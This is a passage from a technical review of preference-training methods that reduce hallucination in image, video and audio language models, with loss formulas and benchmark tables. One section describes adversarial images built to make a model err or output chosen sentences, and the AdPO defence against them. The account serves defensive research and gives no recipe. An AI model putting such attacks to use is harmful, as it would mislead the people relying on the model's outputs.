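The focus pairs use the ordinary DPO loss with the original image, and the robustness pairs use $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}}$ with the noisy one. Zhang and colleagues add what they call a calibration loss, although it has nothing to do with matching confidence to accuracy. It uses the gain in an answer's log-probability when the model has the crop ($m^{+}$) rather than the partly erased image ($m^{-}$):

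$$G_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, m^{+}) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, m^{-}),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{calib}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[G_\theta(y_w) - G_{\text{ref}}(y_l)]\big).$$

The rejected answer's gain is computed with the frozen reference model, so it serves only as a fixed threshold. Training can reduce this loss by making the preferred answer more probable with the crop or less probable with the region erased.

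Unlike the DPO loss, this loss doesn't start at ln 2. The model wrote the preferred answer with the crop and the rejected answer with the erased image, so the preferred answer probably has a positive gain from the start and the rejected answer a negative one. With gains of +6 and −4 and $\beta = 0.1$, the margin starts at 1, the loss at 0.31, and the pair's weight in training at 0.27 instead of 0.5.

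The full objective combines the three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = w_f\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{focus}} + 0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{calib}}) + w_r\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}}.$$

The weight on the focus losses and the weight on the robustness loss both start at 0.5, and each image can shift them by up to 0.2 in opposite directions. The focus losses get more weight if the crop has a higher CLIP score for matching the question than the whole image does, and the robustness loss gets more if the crop's score is lower. In a random sample of 500 training examples, the crop's score was always at least 6% higher, so the robustness loss probably almost never gets the larger weight. The CLIP comparison also doesn't measure how sensitive the model is to noise.

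### Results on clean images

The table compares P²-DPO with DPO and V-DPO, which both use RLHF-V's human-corrected pairs. V-DPO is a variant of DPO that adds visual guidance. The base model is LLaVA-1.5-7B. All figures are percentages except POPE's F1, which is on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training | POPE F1 | HallusionBench accuracy | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | AMBER CHAIR | AMBER Hal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
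| None | 85.1 | 48.2 | 62 | 7.8 | 36.4 |
| DPO, human pairs | 86.4 | 51.3 | 60 | 6.4 | 34.5 |
| V-DPO, human pairs | 87.3 | 51.6 | 56 | 5.6 | 27.3 |
| P²-DPO, own pairs | 87.4 | 55.6 | 56 | 5.9 | 26.7 |

P²-DPO beat plain DPO on every measure without human corrections. Its lead over V-DPO is small except on HallusionBench, so training on human-corrected pairs can work nearly as well with a better objective than plain DPO's.

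Zhang and colleagues don't list AMBER coverage, but the other AMBER scores suggest that the model didn't simply describe less. If descriptions kept naming the same number of objects and the errors were independent, the fall in CHAIR from 7.8% to 5.9% would by itself lower Hal to about 29%. The actual figure is only slightly lower, at 26.7%, so shorter descriptions probably account for little of the improvement.

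The evidence that training sharpened the model's attention is weaker. On TextVQA, attention inside the box containing the answer was 14.7 times the attention outside it before training and 18.7 times afterwards. Those figures match the ones Zhang and colleagues give for the fourteenth layer alone. Averaged over all layers, the ratio rose only from 5.54 to 5.64.

Their ablation removes one component at a time. The first row below repeats the untrained model's scores from the main comparison.

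| Training | POPE F1 | AMBER Hal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 36.4 |
| Robustness pairs only | 85.8 | 34.7 |
| Focus pairs only | 85.3 | 33.6 |
| Both, without the calibration loss | 86.2 | 33.1 |
| Both, with equal weights | 86.7 | 31.2 |
| Full method | 87.4 | 29.3 |

Each kind of pair alone gave only a small improvement, and using both helped more than expected from their separate gains. But the full method has an AMBER Hal of 29.3% here and 26.7% in the main comparison, with no explanation for the difference. That 2.6-point gap is about 26 descriptions, since AMBER has 1,004 images. The apparent benefit of the adjustable weights is smaller than this gap, at 1.9 points, so it may be noise.

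### Results on noisy images

To test robustness, Zhang and colleagues added Gaussian noise of increasing strength to POPE's images. P²-DPO scored 2.3 F1 points higher than the original LLaVA on clean images and over 4 points higher at a noise standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.20$, so only about two points of the latter lead are specific to noise. All the models scored lower under heavy noise.

The training pairs also included Gaussian noise, so this test covers a kind of damage the model was trained on. The ablation used only clean benchmarks, so it doesn't show whether the robustness pairs produced the extra two points.

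Zhang and colleagues also point out that the trained model answered correctly about some pictures that people found hard to recognise. The image encoder may pick up patterns that people miss, or the model may have guessed from what such scenes usually contain. We can't tell which from a correct yes or no.

### The conflict between sensitivity and stability

mDPO's conditional term makes the correct answer less probable when the image is worse, while robustness training makes it more probable. Suppose a developer uses both losses with the same noisy image, the same $\beta$ and equal weights. At the start of training, their gradients on the correct answer's log-probability given the noisy image are equal and opposite, so they cancel. The remaining gradients make the correct answer more probable with the clean image and the rejected answer less probable with the noisy one.

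The two aims are still compatible, because the conditional term compares images and the robustness loss compares answers. For example, a model could give "toaster" a probability of 0.6 with the clean photo and 0.3 with the noisy one, where "fridge" gets only 0.1. It would then keep the same answer with less confidence, which is sensible when the image is poorer. But the balance between the losses depends on their weights, not on whether the noisy image still contains the evidence.

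P²-DPO has a version of this conflict. Its calibration loss lowers the preferred answer's probability when part of the relevant region is erased, while its robustness loss favours the clean-image answer under noise. The two losses are compatible if the erasure removes the evidence and the noise preserves it. However, Zhang and colleagues describe the erasure as mild, and their filter checks fluency and log-probability, not whether a noisy image can still support the answer.

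Other researchers have used Gaussian noise for the opposite purpose. *CHiP* (2025) treats the noisy image as the rejected one, so training should make the correct answer less probable when the model sees that image. It worked best with noise added in 500 small steps. *CHiP* attributes the weaker results with fewer steps to the two images being too similar, which makes the preference label ambiguous. A lightly noised image may still support the correct answer. *MCM-DPO* (2025), a method for writing image descriptions for blind users, also uses noise for the rejected image and worked best at 700 steps. Converting these step counts into P²-DPO's $\sigma$ would require knowing how much noise each step adds.

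### One photo at rising noise

A simple calculation can show where the right response changes from answering to abstaining. Take a photo of a distant bus, with pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 and independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on every pixel. Suppose two equally likely scenes differ in brightness by $c$ over $n$ pixels. Averaging those pixels shrinks the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so an ideal observer picks the right scene with probability

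$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{c\sqrt{n}}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table uses $c = 0.3$ and three questions about the same photo.

| Question | Pixels that differ | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the route number 3 or 8? | 9 | 100% | 99% | 82% | 67% | 59% |
| Is the door open or closed? | 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 77% |
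| Is the bus light or dark? | 2,500 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If a developer wants only answers that are at least 90% reliable, the model should start abstaining at $\sigma \approx 0.35$ for the question about the route number, at about 1.2 for the door, and at about 5.9 for the shade of the bus. A single noise threshold can't work for all three questions, even though they concern the same picture.

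At $\sigma = 0.5$, a robustness pair about the shade of the bus teaches the model to keep an answer that the noisy image still supports. A pair about the route number encourages hallucination, because it teaches the model to give the number from the clean photo when the noisy image no longer reliably supports it. A better pair at that noise level would rank abstaining above giving either number.

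Real models would switch earlier than these figures suggest, because they don't combine pixels ideally and often shrink the image first. The point at which a model switches therefore depends on the model as well as the question.

Benchmark results vary in the same way. *VisualDeltas* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduced images to 10% of their original width and height, leaving 1% of the pixels. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 67.9% to 33.5% on HiTab, a benchmark of questions about tables, but only from 24.9% to 24.0% on MathVision, a benchmark of math problems with diagrams.

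*Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (Parikh, Fein-Ashley et al., 2026) reports a similar contrast under severe noise. LLaVA-1.5's score on OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, fell from 31.4 to 15.8, while its ScienceQA score fell only from 69.5 to 68.2.

A flat score doesn't prove that the damaged image is still readable, since the model may not have needed the image to answer. Qwen2.5-VL's score on ScienceQA fell from 87.3 to 77.3 under the same noise, so some of those questions do depend on fine detail.

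Average accuracy also doesn't show the level of degradation at which each question becomes unanswerable. In *The Illusion of Grounding*, accuracy fell gradually under moderate blur and broke down under heavy blur and with small crops. One would expect a gradual decline if different questions become unanswerable at different levels. To find the level for each question, a developer would have to test the question at several levels, much as Barua and colleagues did when they blurred every image at five strengths.

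### Low-resolution pairs

VisualDeltas avoids the conflict by never training on a damaged image. The model answers each question with the full-resolution image and again with the 10% version. DPO then trains it to prefer the first answer to the second, given the full-resolution image. One variant of the method uses every pair, while the other keeps only pairs in which the first answer is right and the second wrong, which requires a known correct answer. On HiTab, 2,841 of 7,417 examples (38.3%) passed this filter.

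The training used only sharp images, but it also helped with low-resolution ones. The table shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy, in percent, after training on HiTab, on two other benchmarks, WikiTQ (also tables) and GQA (photographs). For the fine-tuning row, the model was trained only on its own correct answers.

| Training | WikiTQ, full | WikiTQ, 10% | GQA, full | GQA, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.4 |
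| Supervised fine-tuning | 65.9 | 45.4 | 39.1 | 32.3 |
| DPO, all pairs | 67.2 | 48.0 | 42.1 | 36.8 |
| DPO, filtered pairs | 69.9 | 51.0 | 42.9 | 36.7 |

On WikiTQ, training on filtered pairs reduced the accuracy lost to low resolution from 26 points to 19. On GQA, the loss stayed at about six points. The model improved by similar amounts on sharp and low-resolution photographs, so it became more accurate overall but no more stable.

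Even on WikiTQ, some of the gain may come from learning how to answer questions about tables rather than from visual robustness. Fine-tuning on correct answers also raised the low-resolution score by more than five points, while slightly lowering the full-resolution score.

The answers to low-resolution images were also consistently longer, especially when wrong, and the trained model's answers became shorter. DPO could therefore have learned to prefer concise answers, which may well be useful, without learning a preference conditional on the image.

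Huang and colleagues got comparable gains when they replaced low resolution with Gaussian noise or motion blur. This fits the idea that the degradation mainly produces a worse answer and its form matters less. In P²-DPO, by contrast, the noisy image is part of the loss, so the kind and strength of noise affect what the model learns to do with that image.

### Perturbing the question

In *TARS*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025) leave the image alone and perturb the question. They argue that DPO lets models latch onto superficial wording in the training data, and that changing words unrelated to the image should weaken this habit. They write the objective as a contest between the model and a perturbation $\varphi$ of the question $x$:

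$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\varphi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(m, \varphi(x), y_w, y_l)\big].$$

In principle, the inner step finds the permitted change that raises the loss the most, and the outer step trains the model to do well despite it. In practice, TARS scores how closely each question token matches the image, then masks or replaces those with the weakest match. Because it doesn't search for the worst case, this is closer to data augmentation of selected words than to worst-case training.

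TARS alters $\lfloor \omega/\Delta P \rfloor + 1$ tokens, where $\Delta P$ is the gap between the two highest token scores and $\omega$ sets the strength. With $\omega = 0.001$ and a gap of 0.0004, it alters three tokens. It alters fewer when the gap is larger, but always at least one.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the AMBER Hal score was 35.4% before training, 26.4% after DPO and 13.2% after TARS with masking. Coverage rose from 51.7% to 56.6% with DPO and 59.6% with TARS, so the model didn't improve by saying less. When TARS didn't choose tokens by their match to the image, Hal rose to 17.7%, so most of the gain over DPO remained. In a separate sweep of perturbation strength, Hal was 15.4% at $\omega = 0.0001$, 13.2% at 0.001 and 20.2% at 0.01. The highest strength probably did worst because strong perturbations damage the meaning of the question.

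TARS also includes a loss that compares the frequency spectra of the network's internal vectors. In the printed formula, the trained model's spectrum appears in the numerator of both fractions and cancels, so the loss couldn't change the model. The code presumably computes something else, since removing the loss raised Hal from 13.2% to 15.1%.

All these results come from tests on unaltered images and questions. They are good evidence that perturbing the question during training reduces hallucination, but they don't show whether the model's answers stay stable when its inputs change.

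### Adversarial images

Adversarial noise, unlike random noise, is designed to cause errors. An attacker makes small, calculated changes to an image, usually invisible, so that the model produces an error. This is the clearest case for stability training because a person can still find the evidence in the altered image and the original answer is still correct.

*AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) defends against adversarial images by using preference training to adjust only the image encoder. The first term of its loss trains the model to favour its answer to the clean image over its answer to the adversarial one. Each answer is paired with a different image, so $Z$ doesn't cancel, just as it doesn't in mDPO's conditional term. The first term can also fall without the model learning what to say about the adversarial image. A second term therefore raises the probability of the clean-image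 answer given the adversarial image, with more weight on tokens to which the model already assigns high probability.

Liu, Gui and colleagues tested the encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 randomly sampled images per benchmark. On VQAv2, a general question-answering benchmark, the original model's accuracy fell from 74.5% on clean images to 2.9% under attack. With AdPO, accuracy was 73.6% on clean images and 52.3% under the same attack. The strongest earlier defence in the comparison scored 71.0% and 38.4%. When the attack was twice as strong as the one used in training, accuracy with AdPO fell to 37.6%.

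In a separate test, attackers tried to make the model output particular sentences. They succeeded in all 100 attempts against the original encoder and in none against AdPO. With 100 attempts, the true success rate against AdPO could still be about 3%. The test is also a poor guide to performance under ordinary blur or poor lighting, which can remove evidence that adversarial noise leaves in place.

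### Stability without preference pairs

Parikh and colleagues' method, latent denoising, is applied during ordinary instruction tuning and uses no preferred or rejected answers. After the projector converts the image patches into vectors for the language model, the method corrupts about 12% of these vectors and trains the model to recover the originals as well as answer the question.

For 10% of the patches, mostly visually prominent ones, the method mixes Gaussian noise $\epsilon_i$ into the patch vector $z_i$:

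$$\tilde z_i = (1-\tau_i)\,z_i + \tau_i\,\epsilon_i, \qquad \tau_i \text{ uniform between } 0 \text{ and } 0.15.$$

It replaces another 2%, mostly less prominent patches, with a learned mask vector. A small decoder then takes the language model's vectors from the middle of the network and predicts the features $f_i$ that the frozen image encoder produced for the clean patches. The main loss for a prediction $\hat f_i$ is

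$$2 - 2\cos(\hat f_i, f_i),$$

which is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 2 when they are at right angles. Two further losses preserve the similarities between patches and keep the predictions for different patches distinct. After training, developers discard the decoder and switch off the corruption, so answering a question costs no more than before.

Parikh and colleagues ran broader robustness tests than P²-DPO's. They applied noise, blur, weather effects and digital corruption to benchmark images, each at a moderate and a severe level (3 and 5 on a five-level scale). Their training had corrupted internal vectors, not pixels, so it didn't include these forms of damage. The table gives scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B at the severe level.

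| Benchmark | Training | Clean | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Ordinary | 87.0 | 80.7 | 77.8 | 82.5 | 81.8 |
| POPE | Latent denoising | 87.7 | 82.8 | 80.2 | 84.7 | 83.9 |
| GQA | Ordinary | 61.9 | 57.4 | 56.4 | 59.0 | 58.4 |
| GQA | Latent denoising | 63.5 | 60.4 | 59.7 | 62.0 | 61.6 |
| OCRBench | Ordinary | 31.4 | 15.8 | 12.5 | 26.1 | 18.9 |
| OCRBench | Latent denoising | 32.1 | 17.7 | 14.2 | 28.5 | 21.2 |

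At this level, latent denoising improved scores on all 11 benchmarks under all four kinds of corruption, for both LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The gains are modest but unusually consistent. Part of each gain also appears on clean images. On POPE, for example, the score rose by 2.1 points under severe noise and by 0.7 points on clean images.

These experiments don't show whether latent denoising or preference training works better. P²-DPO got its lead of over four points on noisy POPE images by training on 5,446 preference pairs, while latent denoising used 665,000 instruction examples. They also used different noise levels and baselines, and neither team tested the other's method. The two methods could probably be combined, since latent denoising changes the instruction tuning that comes before preference training.

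Neither method recovers much when the damage destroys fine detail. With latent denoising, LLaVA-1.5 still scored only 17.7 on OCRBench under severe noise, compared with 32.1 on clean images. Part of that loss is unavoidable because some of the text is no longer legible. OCRBench gives no credit for answering that a word is illegible, so that answer scores the same as an invented word.

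## Preference training for sound and video

Speech drowned out by noise is the audio equivalent of illegible text, and the preference losses for images can be applied to it almost unchanged, with a recording in place of the image $m$. Choosing the perturbations takes more thought, because damaging a recording removes different evidence than damaging a photograph does.

### How damage to sound differs from damage to images

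Reversal plays a recording backwards. It preserves the length, loudness and overall mix of frequencies, but it makes speech unintelligible and puts events in the opposite order. A steady hum sounds the same in both directions. If a bell rings before a dog barks, reversing the recording changes the correct answer about which came first, but probably not the answer about whether there is a dog.

Frequency masking deletes chosen frequency bands from a recording. Sounds often occur at the same moment, so cutting out a stretch of time removes all of them. Deleting only the high frequencies could erase birdsong and leave a man's voice almost intact, much as cropping a photo can remove one object and keep another.

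A silent audio file may be a faithful recording of a quiet room, so it is not always equivalent to a blank image. In that case, "Nobody is speaking" is a correct answer, but the model should abstain when asked about the speaker's accent.

For noise, researchers usually give the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_{\text{signal}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}.$$

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, the original sound has 100 times the power of the noise. At 0 dB the two are equal, and at −20 dB the noise has 100 times the power of the sound. The ratio is an average over the clip, so noise that leaves loud speech clear can mask a faint clink of coins.

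Researchers can also replace a video's soundtrack with one from another clip, as Selvakumar and colleagues did, so that the picture and sound are both clean but don't match.

### mDPO on an audio model

In *Hallucination Reduction for LLM-Based Audio Understanding via Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, Cosgrove, Grace and Wang (2026) applied mDPO to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-Audio. They kept the method's DPO, conditional and anchor terms but replaced its cropped image with an altered recording. For multiple-choice questions, they used a randomly chosen wrong option as the rejected answer.

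They tested the model on two benchmarks. DCASE 2025 has multiple-choice questions about recordings, and AH Existence has questions about whether a given sound occurs in a clip that mixes three sounds over a background. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Altered audio used in training | DCASE 2025 | AH Existence |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 56.0 | 55.6 |
| Silence | 66.7 | 81.3 |
| Reversal | 67.1 | 83.0 |
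| Noise | 67.4 | 81.2 |
| Time masking | 66.6 | not tested |
| Frequency masking | 67.3 | 79.2 |
| Reversal, noise and frequency masking | 70.0 | not tested |

The best results are 14.0 points above the base model on DCASE and 27.4 points above it on AH Existence, but it is less clear that the altered audio caused these gains. On DCASE, the five single perturbations scored within 0.8 points of each other, although they remove very different things. Adding noise scored slightly higher than using complete silence. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.02 relative to the waveform's amplitude. If that means the root-mean-square amplitude, the signal-to-noise ratio was about 34 dB, and the noise removed almost no evidence. Combining three perturbations scored highest, but it also tripled the number of training examples, so the extra 2.6 points may only reflect longer training.

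### What the ablation attributes to the altered audio

Cosgrove and colleagues also removed the loss terms one at a time, using silence as the altered audio and measuring accuracy on a validation set.

| Training | Accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Full mDPO | 71.4% | – |
| Without the DPO term | 70.4% | 1.0 |
| Without the conditional term | 68.9% | 2.5 |
| Without the anchor | 64.0% | 7.4 |
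| No training | 56.0% | 15.4 |

Only the conditional term uses altered audio, and removing it reduced the 15.4-point gain by 2.5 points. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.20 to 0.10 reduced the gain by almost as much, 2.0 points.

The anchor mattered most, and its gradient suggests why:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta\,\rho(y_w \mid m)\big)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, m).$$

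This points in the same direction as supervised fine-tuning on the correct answer, with a weight that starts at $\beta/2$ and shrinks as the answer becomes more probable. mDPO therefore includes something close to ordinary training on labelled questions. The training questions came from the same datasets as the test questions, so the model could have improved by learning the format and the typical answers. Cosgrove and colleagues don't report a comparison with supervised fine-tuning or plain DPO on the test sets, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on mDPO.

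Contrastive decoding, which involves no training, reached 76.7% on AH Existence, 21 points above the base model. The scoring required an exact match with "yes" or "no", so the base model may have lost points just for answering in a sentence.

Training with silence can even teach the model the wrong behavior on these questions. If the question is whether a dog barks and the right answer is no, a silent clip supports that answer at least as well as the original does, but the conditional term trains the model to give "no" a lower probability when the clip is silent.

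Most of the DCASE gain came from the general questions that the benchmark calls complex, where training with the three perturbations raised accuracy from 62.3% to 80.0%. On questions about timing, accuracy rose only from 39.2% to 43.8%. Training with reversal, the perturbation that disrupts timing most directly, gave 44.1%, one point more than training with silence. Two leading entries in the DCASE challenge, which were trained on additional data, scored above 60% on the timing questions.

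The results are reasonable evidence that mDPO makes Qwen2-Audio more accurate on familiar kinds of question. They are not evidence that it makes the model robust to poor recordings, because all the test recordings were intact.

### Sounds that the picture implies

The helicopter sound that Qwen2.5-Omni hallucinated was a case of cross-modal misalignment, in which a model reports a sound because the picture implies it. *Don't Let the Video Speak* (Baid, Xue and Grauman, 2026) gives a similar example of a model that reports a siren because the video shows a police car, although the car is silent.

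Removing or replacing the video while keeping the same soundtrack can show why a model reports a sound that isn't there. If the model stops reporting a siren when the police car is no longer shown, the picture led it to report the siren. Removing the audio instead wouldn't separate the picture's influence from the question's.

Video seems to interfere with answers about sound more than audio interferes with answers about the picture. Baid and colleagues tested Video-LLaMA2, an open 7-billion-parameter model. Its score on questions about sound fell from 76.8 to 74.0 when they gave it more video frames, but its score on questions about the picture rose from 61.5 to 77.2 when they added the audio.

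### OmniDPO

*OMNIDPO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 9,141 preference pairs from 1,076 videos. To make a preferred answer, an audio model describes the soundtrack, and a vision-language model then answers using the video and that description. The same vision-language model writes the rejected answer from the video alone. In one pair, the preferred answer describes a band singing for a music video, while the rejected one describes the band posing silently for a photoshoot. Two annotators checked each example and removed the bad ones.

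The loss adds an audio term and a video term to DPO. With $v$ for the video, $a$ for the audio and $a^-$ for a worse version of the audio, the audio term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aud}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w \mid v, a) - \rho(y_w \mid v, a^-)]\big).$$

The video term has the same form, with a worse video and the original audio. Both terms are versions of mDPO's conditional term. The audio term keeps the video the same, so a model that infers every sound from the picture can't reduce that term.

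Chen and colleagues describe the worse input as muted audio or masked video when they present the losses, but as an input with added Gaussian noise when they describe the data. The difference matters because muting removes the evidence for a sound, while mild noise leaves the sound audible.

They tested the method on AVHBench, which has yes/no questions about sounds the picture might suggest and objects the sound might suggest. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on questions about sound rose from 67.6% to 77.5%, compared with 68.7% for DPO on the text pairs alone. Its accuracy on questions about the picture rose from 74.1% to 84.4%, while DPO lowered it to 71.7%. A second model, MiniCPM-o-2.6, gained 3.9 and 2.2 points.

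Training on only one sense can make a model worse at the other. In a longer version of *OMNIDPO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also trained Qwen2.5-Omni with each added term alone. The video term alone lowered the share of absent items the model correctly rejected from 78.0% to 63.0% on one set of audio questions in CMM, another hallucination benchmark. With both terms, the share was 83.5%.

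### Pairs with swapped soundtracks

Baid and colleagues' method, ACPO, swaps soundtracks to create cases in which the picture misleads the model. They object that adding noise doesn't create such cases, because a noisy soundtrack still matches its video. For example, a siren with added noise still matches a video of a police car.

They started with 5,000 captioned clips and had GPT-5 split each caption into a part about what the clip shows and a part about what it sounds like. Let clip A have video $v_A$ and audio $a_A$, and let $a_B$ be the soundtrack of another clip. For an attribution pair, the model receives $v_A$ with $a_B$ and a request to describe the sound. The preferred answer describes the sound in clip B, and the rejected answer describes the picture in clip A:

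$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attr}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_B^{\text{sound}} \mid v_A, a_B) - \rho(y_A^{\text{picture}} \mid v_A, a_B)]\big).$$

Both answers are to the same input, so $Z$ cancels. A sensitivity pair compares the full caption of clip A under its own soundtrack and under the swapped one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sens}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_A^{\text{full}} \mid v_A, a_A) - \rho(y_A^{\text{full}} \mid v_A, a_B)]\big).$$

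Here $Z$ doesn't cancel, as in mDPO's conditional term.

Each kind of pair has a weakness. In an attribution pair, the rejected answer describes a police car rather than falsely reporting a siren. The model could therefore reduce the loss by learning to mention sounds whenever the question is about sound, without making more use of the audio. In a sensitivity pair, the description of the picture is still true after the swap, but the loss pushes down the probability of the whole caption. This may be why training on sensitivity pairs alone lowered accuracy on questions about the picture below the base model's.

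The ablation suggests that swapping the soundtrack helps. Attribution pairs worked worst when Baid and colleagues kept the original soundtrack, and best when the new one was very different from what one would expect from the video. If the pairs taught only a style of wording, the swap should have made little difference.

The final training mix was 60% ACPO pairs and 40% OmniDPO-style pairs. For Video-LLaMA2, Baid and colleagues trained only the projector that converts audio vectors for the language model, which took about three hours on one graphics processor. They then asked the model to describe the sound in 400 ordinary clips and 400 with swapped soundtracks. They scored the descriptions with CIDEr, which measures overlap with a reference caption and gives more weight to distinctive phrases.

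| Training of Video-LLaMA2 | Original soundtrack | Swapped soundtrack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 13.1 |
| DPO | 27.6 | 16.5 |
| OmniDPO | 33.0 | 18.9 |
| ACPO | 43.6 | 30.6 |

After ACPO, the model described mismatched soundtracks slightly better than the base model had described matching ones. The picture still interfered, since swapping the soundtrack lowered the score by 13 points after training, compared with 15 before. A language model wrote the reference captions, but people checked a tenth of them and found 95% of those accurate. The CIDEr score for descriptions of the picture changed little, falling from 28.5 to 27.6 on the original clips.

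### Hearing better or saying no more often

The tendency to answer yes makes the yes/no results harder to interpret. Before training with OmniDPO, Qwen2.5-Omni answered yes to 81% of AVHBench's questions about sound. A model can become more accurate on such a test just by raising its threshold for answering yes.

Signal detection theory, a statistical treatment of yes/no decisions, separates the two effects. If $H$ is the share of present sounds to which the model says yes and $F$ the share of absent sounds to which it wrongly says yes, then

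$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

measures how well the model tells present from absent sounds, whatever its readiness to say yes. ($\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the measure assumes that the evidence in both cases is normally distributed with equal spread.) The published accuracy and recall figures are enough to calculate it, since half the questions have the answer yes.

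| Model | Training | Present sounds confirmed | Absent sounds rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | None | 98.8% | 36.4% | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | OmniDPO | 94.9% | 60.1% | 1.9 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | None | 78.6% | 67.0% | 1.2 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | OmniDPO | 80.7% | 72.7% | 1.5 |
| Video-LLaMA2 | None | 88.5% | 59.5% | 1.4 |
| Video-LLaMA2 | OmniDPO | 81.6% | 75.2% | 1.6 |
| Video-LLaMA2 | ACPO | 82.8% | 77.0% | 1.7 |

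OmniDPO's ten-point gain on Qwen2.5-Omni is about what a stricter threshold would produce without the model getting any better at distinguishing sounds. The gain is still useful to someone who wants fewer invented sounds. On the other two models, part of the gain seems to come from distinguishing sounds better. The same holds for Qwen2.5-Omni on questions about the picture, where $d'$ rose from 1.4 to 2.1.

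ACPO scored slightly higher than OmniDPO on this test, with 79.9% accuracy against 78.4%. Its lead was larger on CMM questions where the picture can cause the model to infer a sound. The base model rejected 64.5% of the absent sounds, compared with 77.5% with OmniDPO and 82.0% with ACPO. ACPO also improved accuracy on AVHBench's sound questions by 5.6 points for video-SALMONN-2 and 2.6 points for Qwen2.5-Omni.

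### Audio models under noise and silence

None of these experiments tested the trained models at increasing levels of noise. Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, using two open models without further training, Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3. They added white noise at five levels from 20 to −20 dB, and in a separate test silenced 20% to 100% of each recording in scattered chunks. Both models kept most of their accuracy down to about 0 dB and up to 60% silence, then got sharply worse.

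A language model also rated how closely the models' written reasoning matched their reasoning about the clean recording, from 1 (contradictory) to 5 (identical in meaning). A model given only silence should report that there is no sound, and so get a low rating. On MMAU, a benchmark of expert-level audio questions, Audio Flamingo 3 still scored 3.65 with complete silence, and it often described sounds that weren't there. Qwen2.5-Omni reported the silence more often, which lowered its rating to 2.35 on questions about animal sounds. But it scored 3.39 on MMAU, close to Audio Flamingo 3, so its response to silence depended on the questions.

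*HalluAudio* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme failure. Of its 5,720 questions, 192 ask what the speaker says in a recording with no speech. Ten of the 11 models tested answered fewer than 9% of these correctly, including GPT-4o-Audio at 6.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 2.1%. Given one such clip, MiMo-Audio reported the words "Thank you for watching!" and Phi-4-Multimodal reported an invitation to subscribe. These sound like the closing lines of online videos, so the models may be repeating phrases common in their training data.

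The exception, Llama-Omni2, scored 99.9%, but perhaps without using the audio, since in the published example it replied that it had no access to the recording. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same reply when asked whether two voices overlapped in a clip where they did, yet it invented a sentence for the clip without speech. An abstention is therefore weak evidence that a model has detected that sound is missing, unless the same model answers when the sound is present.

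### False premises about a recording

In *MISHAP-Bench*, Soi, Segalini and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 12,000 open-ended questions designed to mislead. Half are about the recording itself, such as how many times a cat meows in a clip that contains only a doorbell. The other half are about related knowledge, such as who recorded the sound of breaking glass and with which microphone. A response counts as grounded if it corrects the premise or admits uncertainty.

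The two best models had almost the same overall hallucination rate, 36.1% for Qwen2.5-Omni and 36.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, but the results that made up those rates differed.

| Type of question | Qwen2.5-Omni | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes an absent sound | 49.6% | 34.8% |
| Contradicts something audible | 49.3% | 55.9% |
| Asks who recorded the clip, where or how | 1.4% | 34.2% |
| Assumes a false fact about the world | 54.6% | 25.8% |

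Qwen2.5-Omni abstained on about three quarters of the knowledge questions about speech and environmental sounds. This helped when nobody could know the answer, but the model still accepted false facts more than half the time, so its frequent abstention did not mean it was checking the premises of the questions.

The judge was a language model given a written description of each clip rather than the audio, so it could mistake a real but undescribed sound for an invented one. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 90.1% of responses. Soi and colleagues also tested four decoding methods. The best, which contrasts the model's predictions with and without the audio, lowered Kimi-Audio's rate from 50.5% to 32.8% but Qwen2.5-Omni's only from 36.1% to 35.9%. They tested no training methods, so the effect of mDPO, OmniDPO or ACPO on these rates is unknown.

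### Abstention as a training target

mDPO and OmniDPO make an answer less probable when the audio is worse, without supplying a better one. Mousavi, Ivry and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorPrompt*, supply it directly. Their method isn't preference training, since it has no rejected answers. It leaves the model frozen and learns eight vectors, called a soft prompt, which it inserts between the audio and the question. For Qwen2.5-Omni this means 28,672 trainable numbers.

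The model first answers each question about the clean recording. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi_P(y_t \mid x, \tilde m),$$

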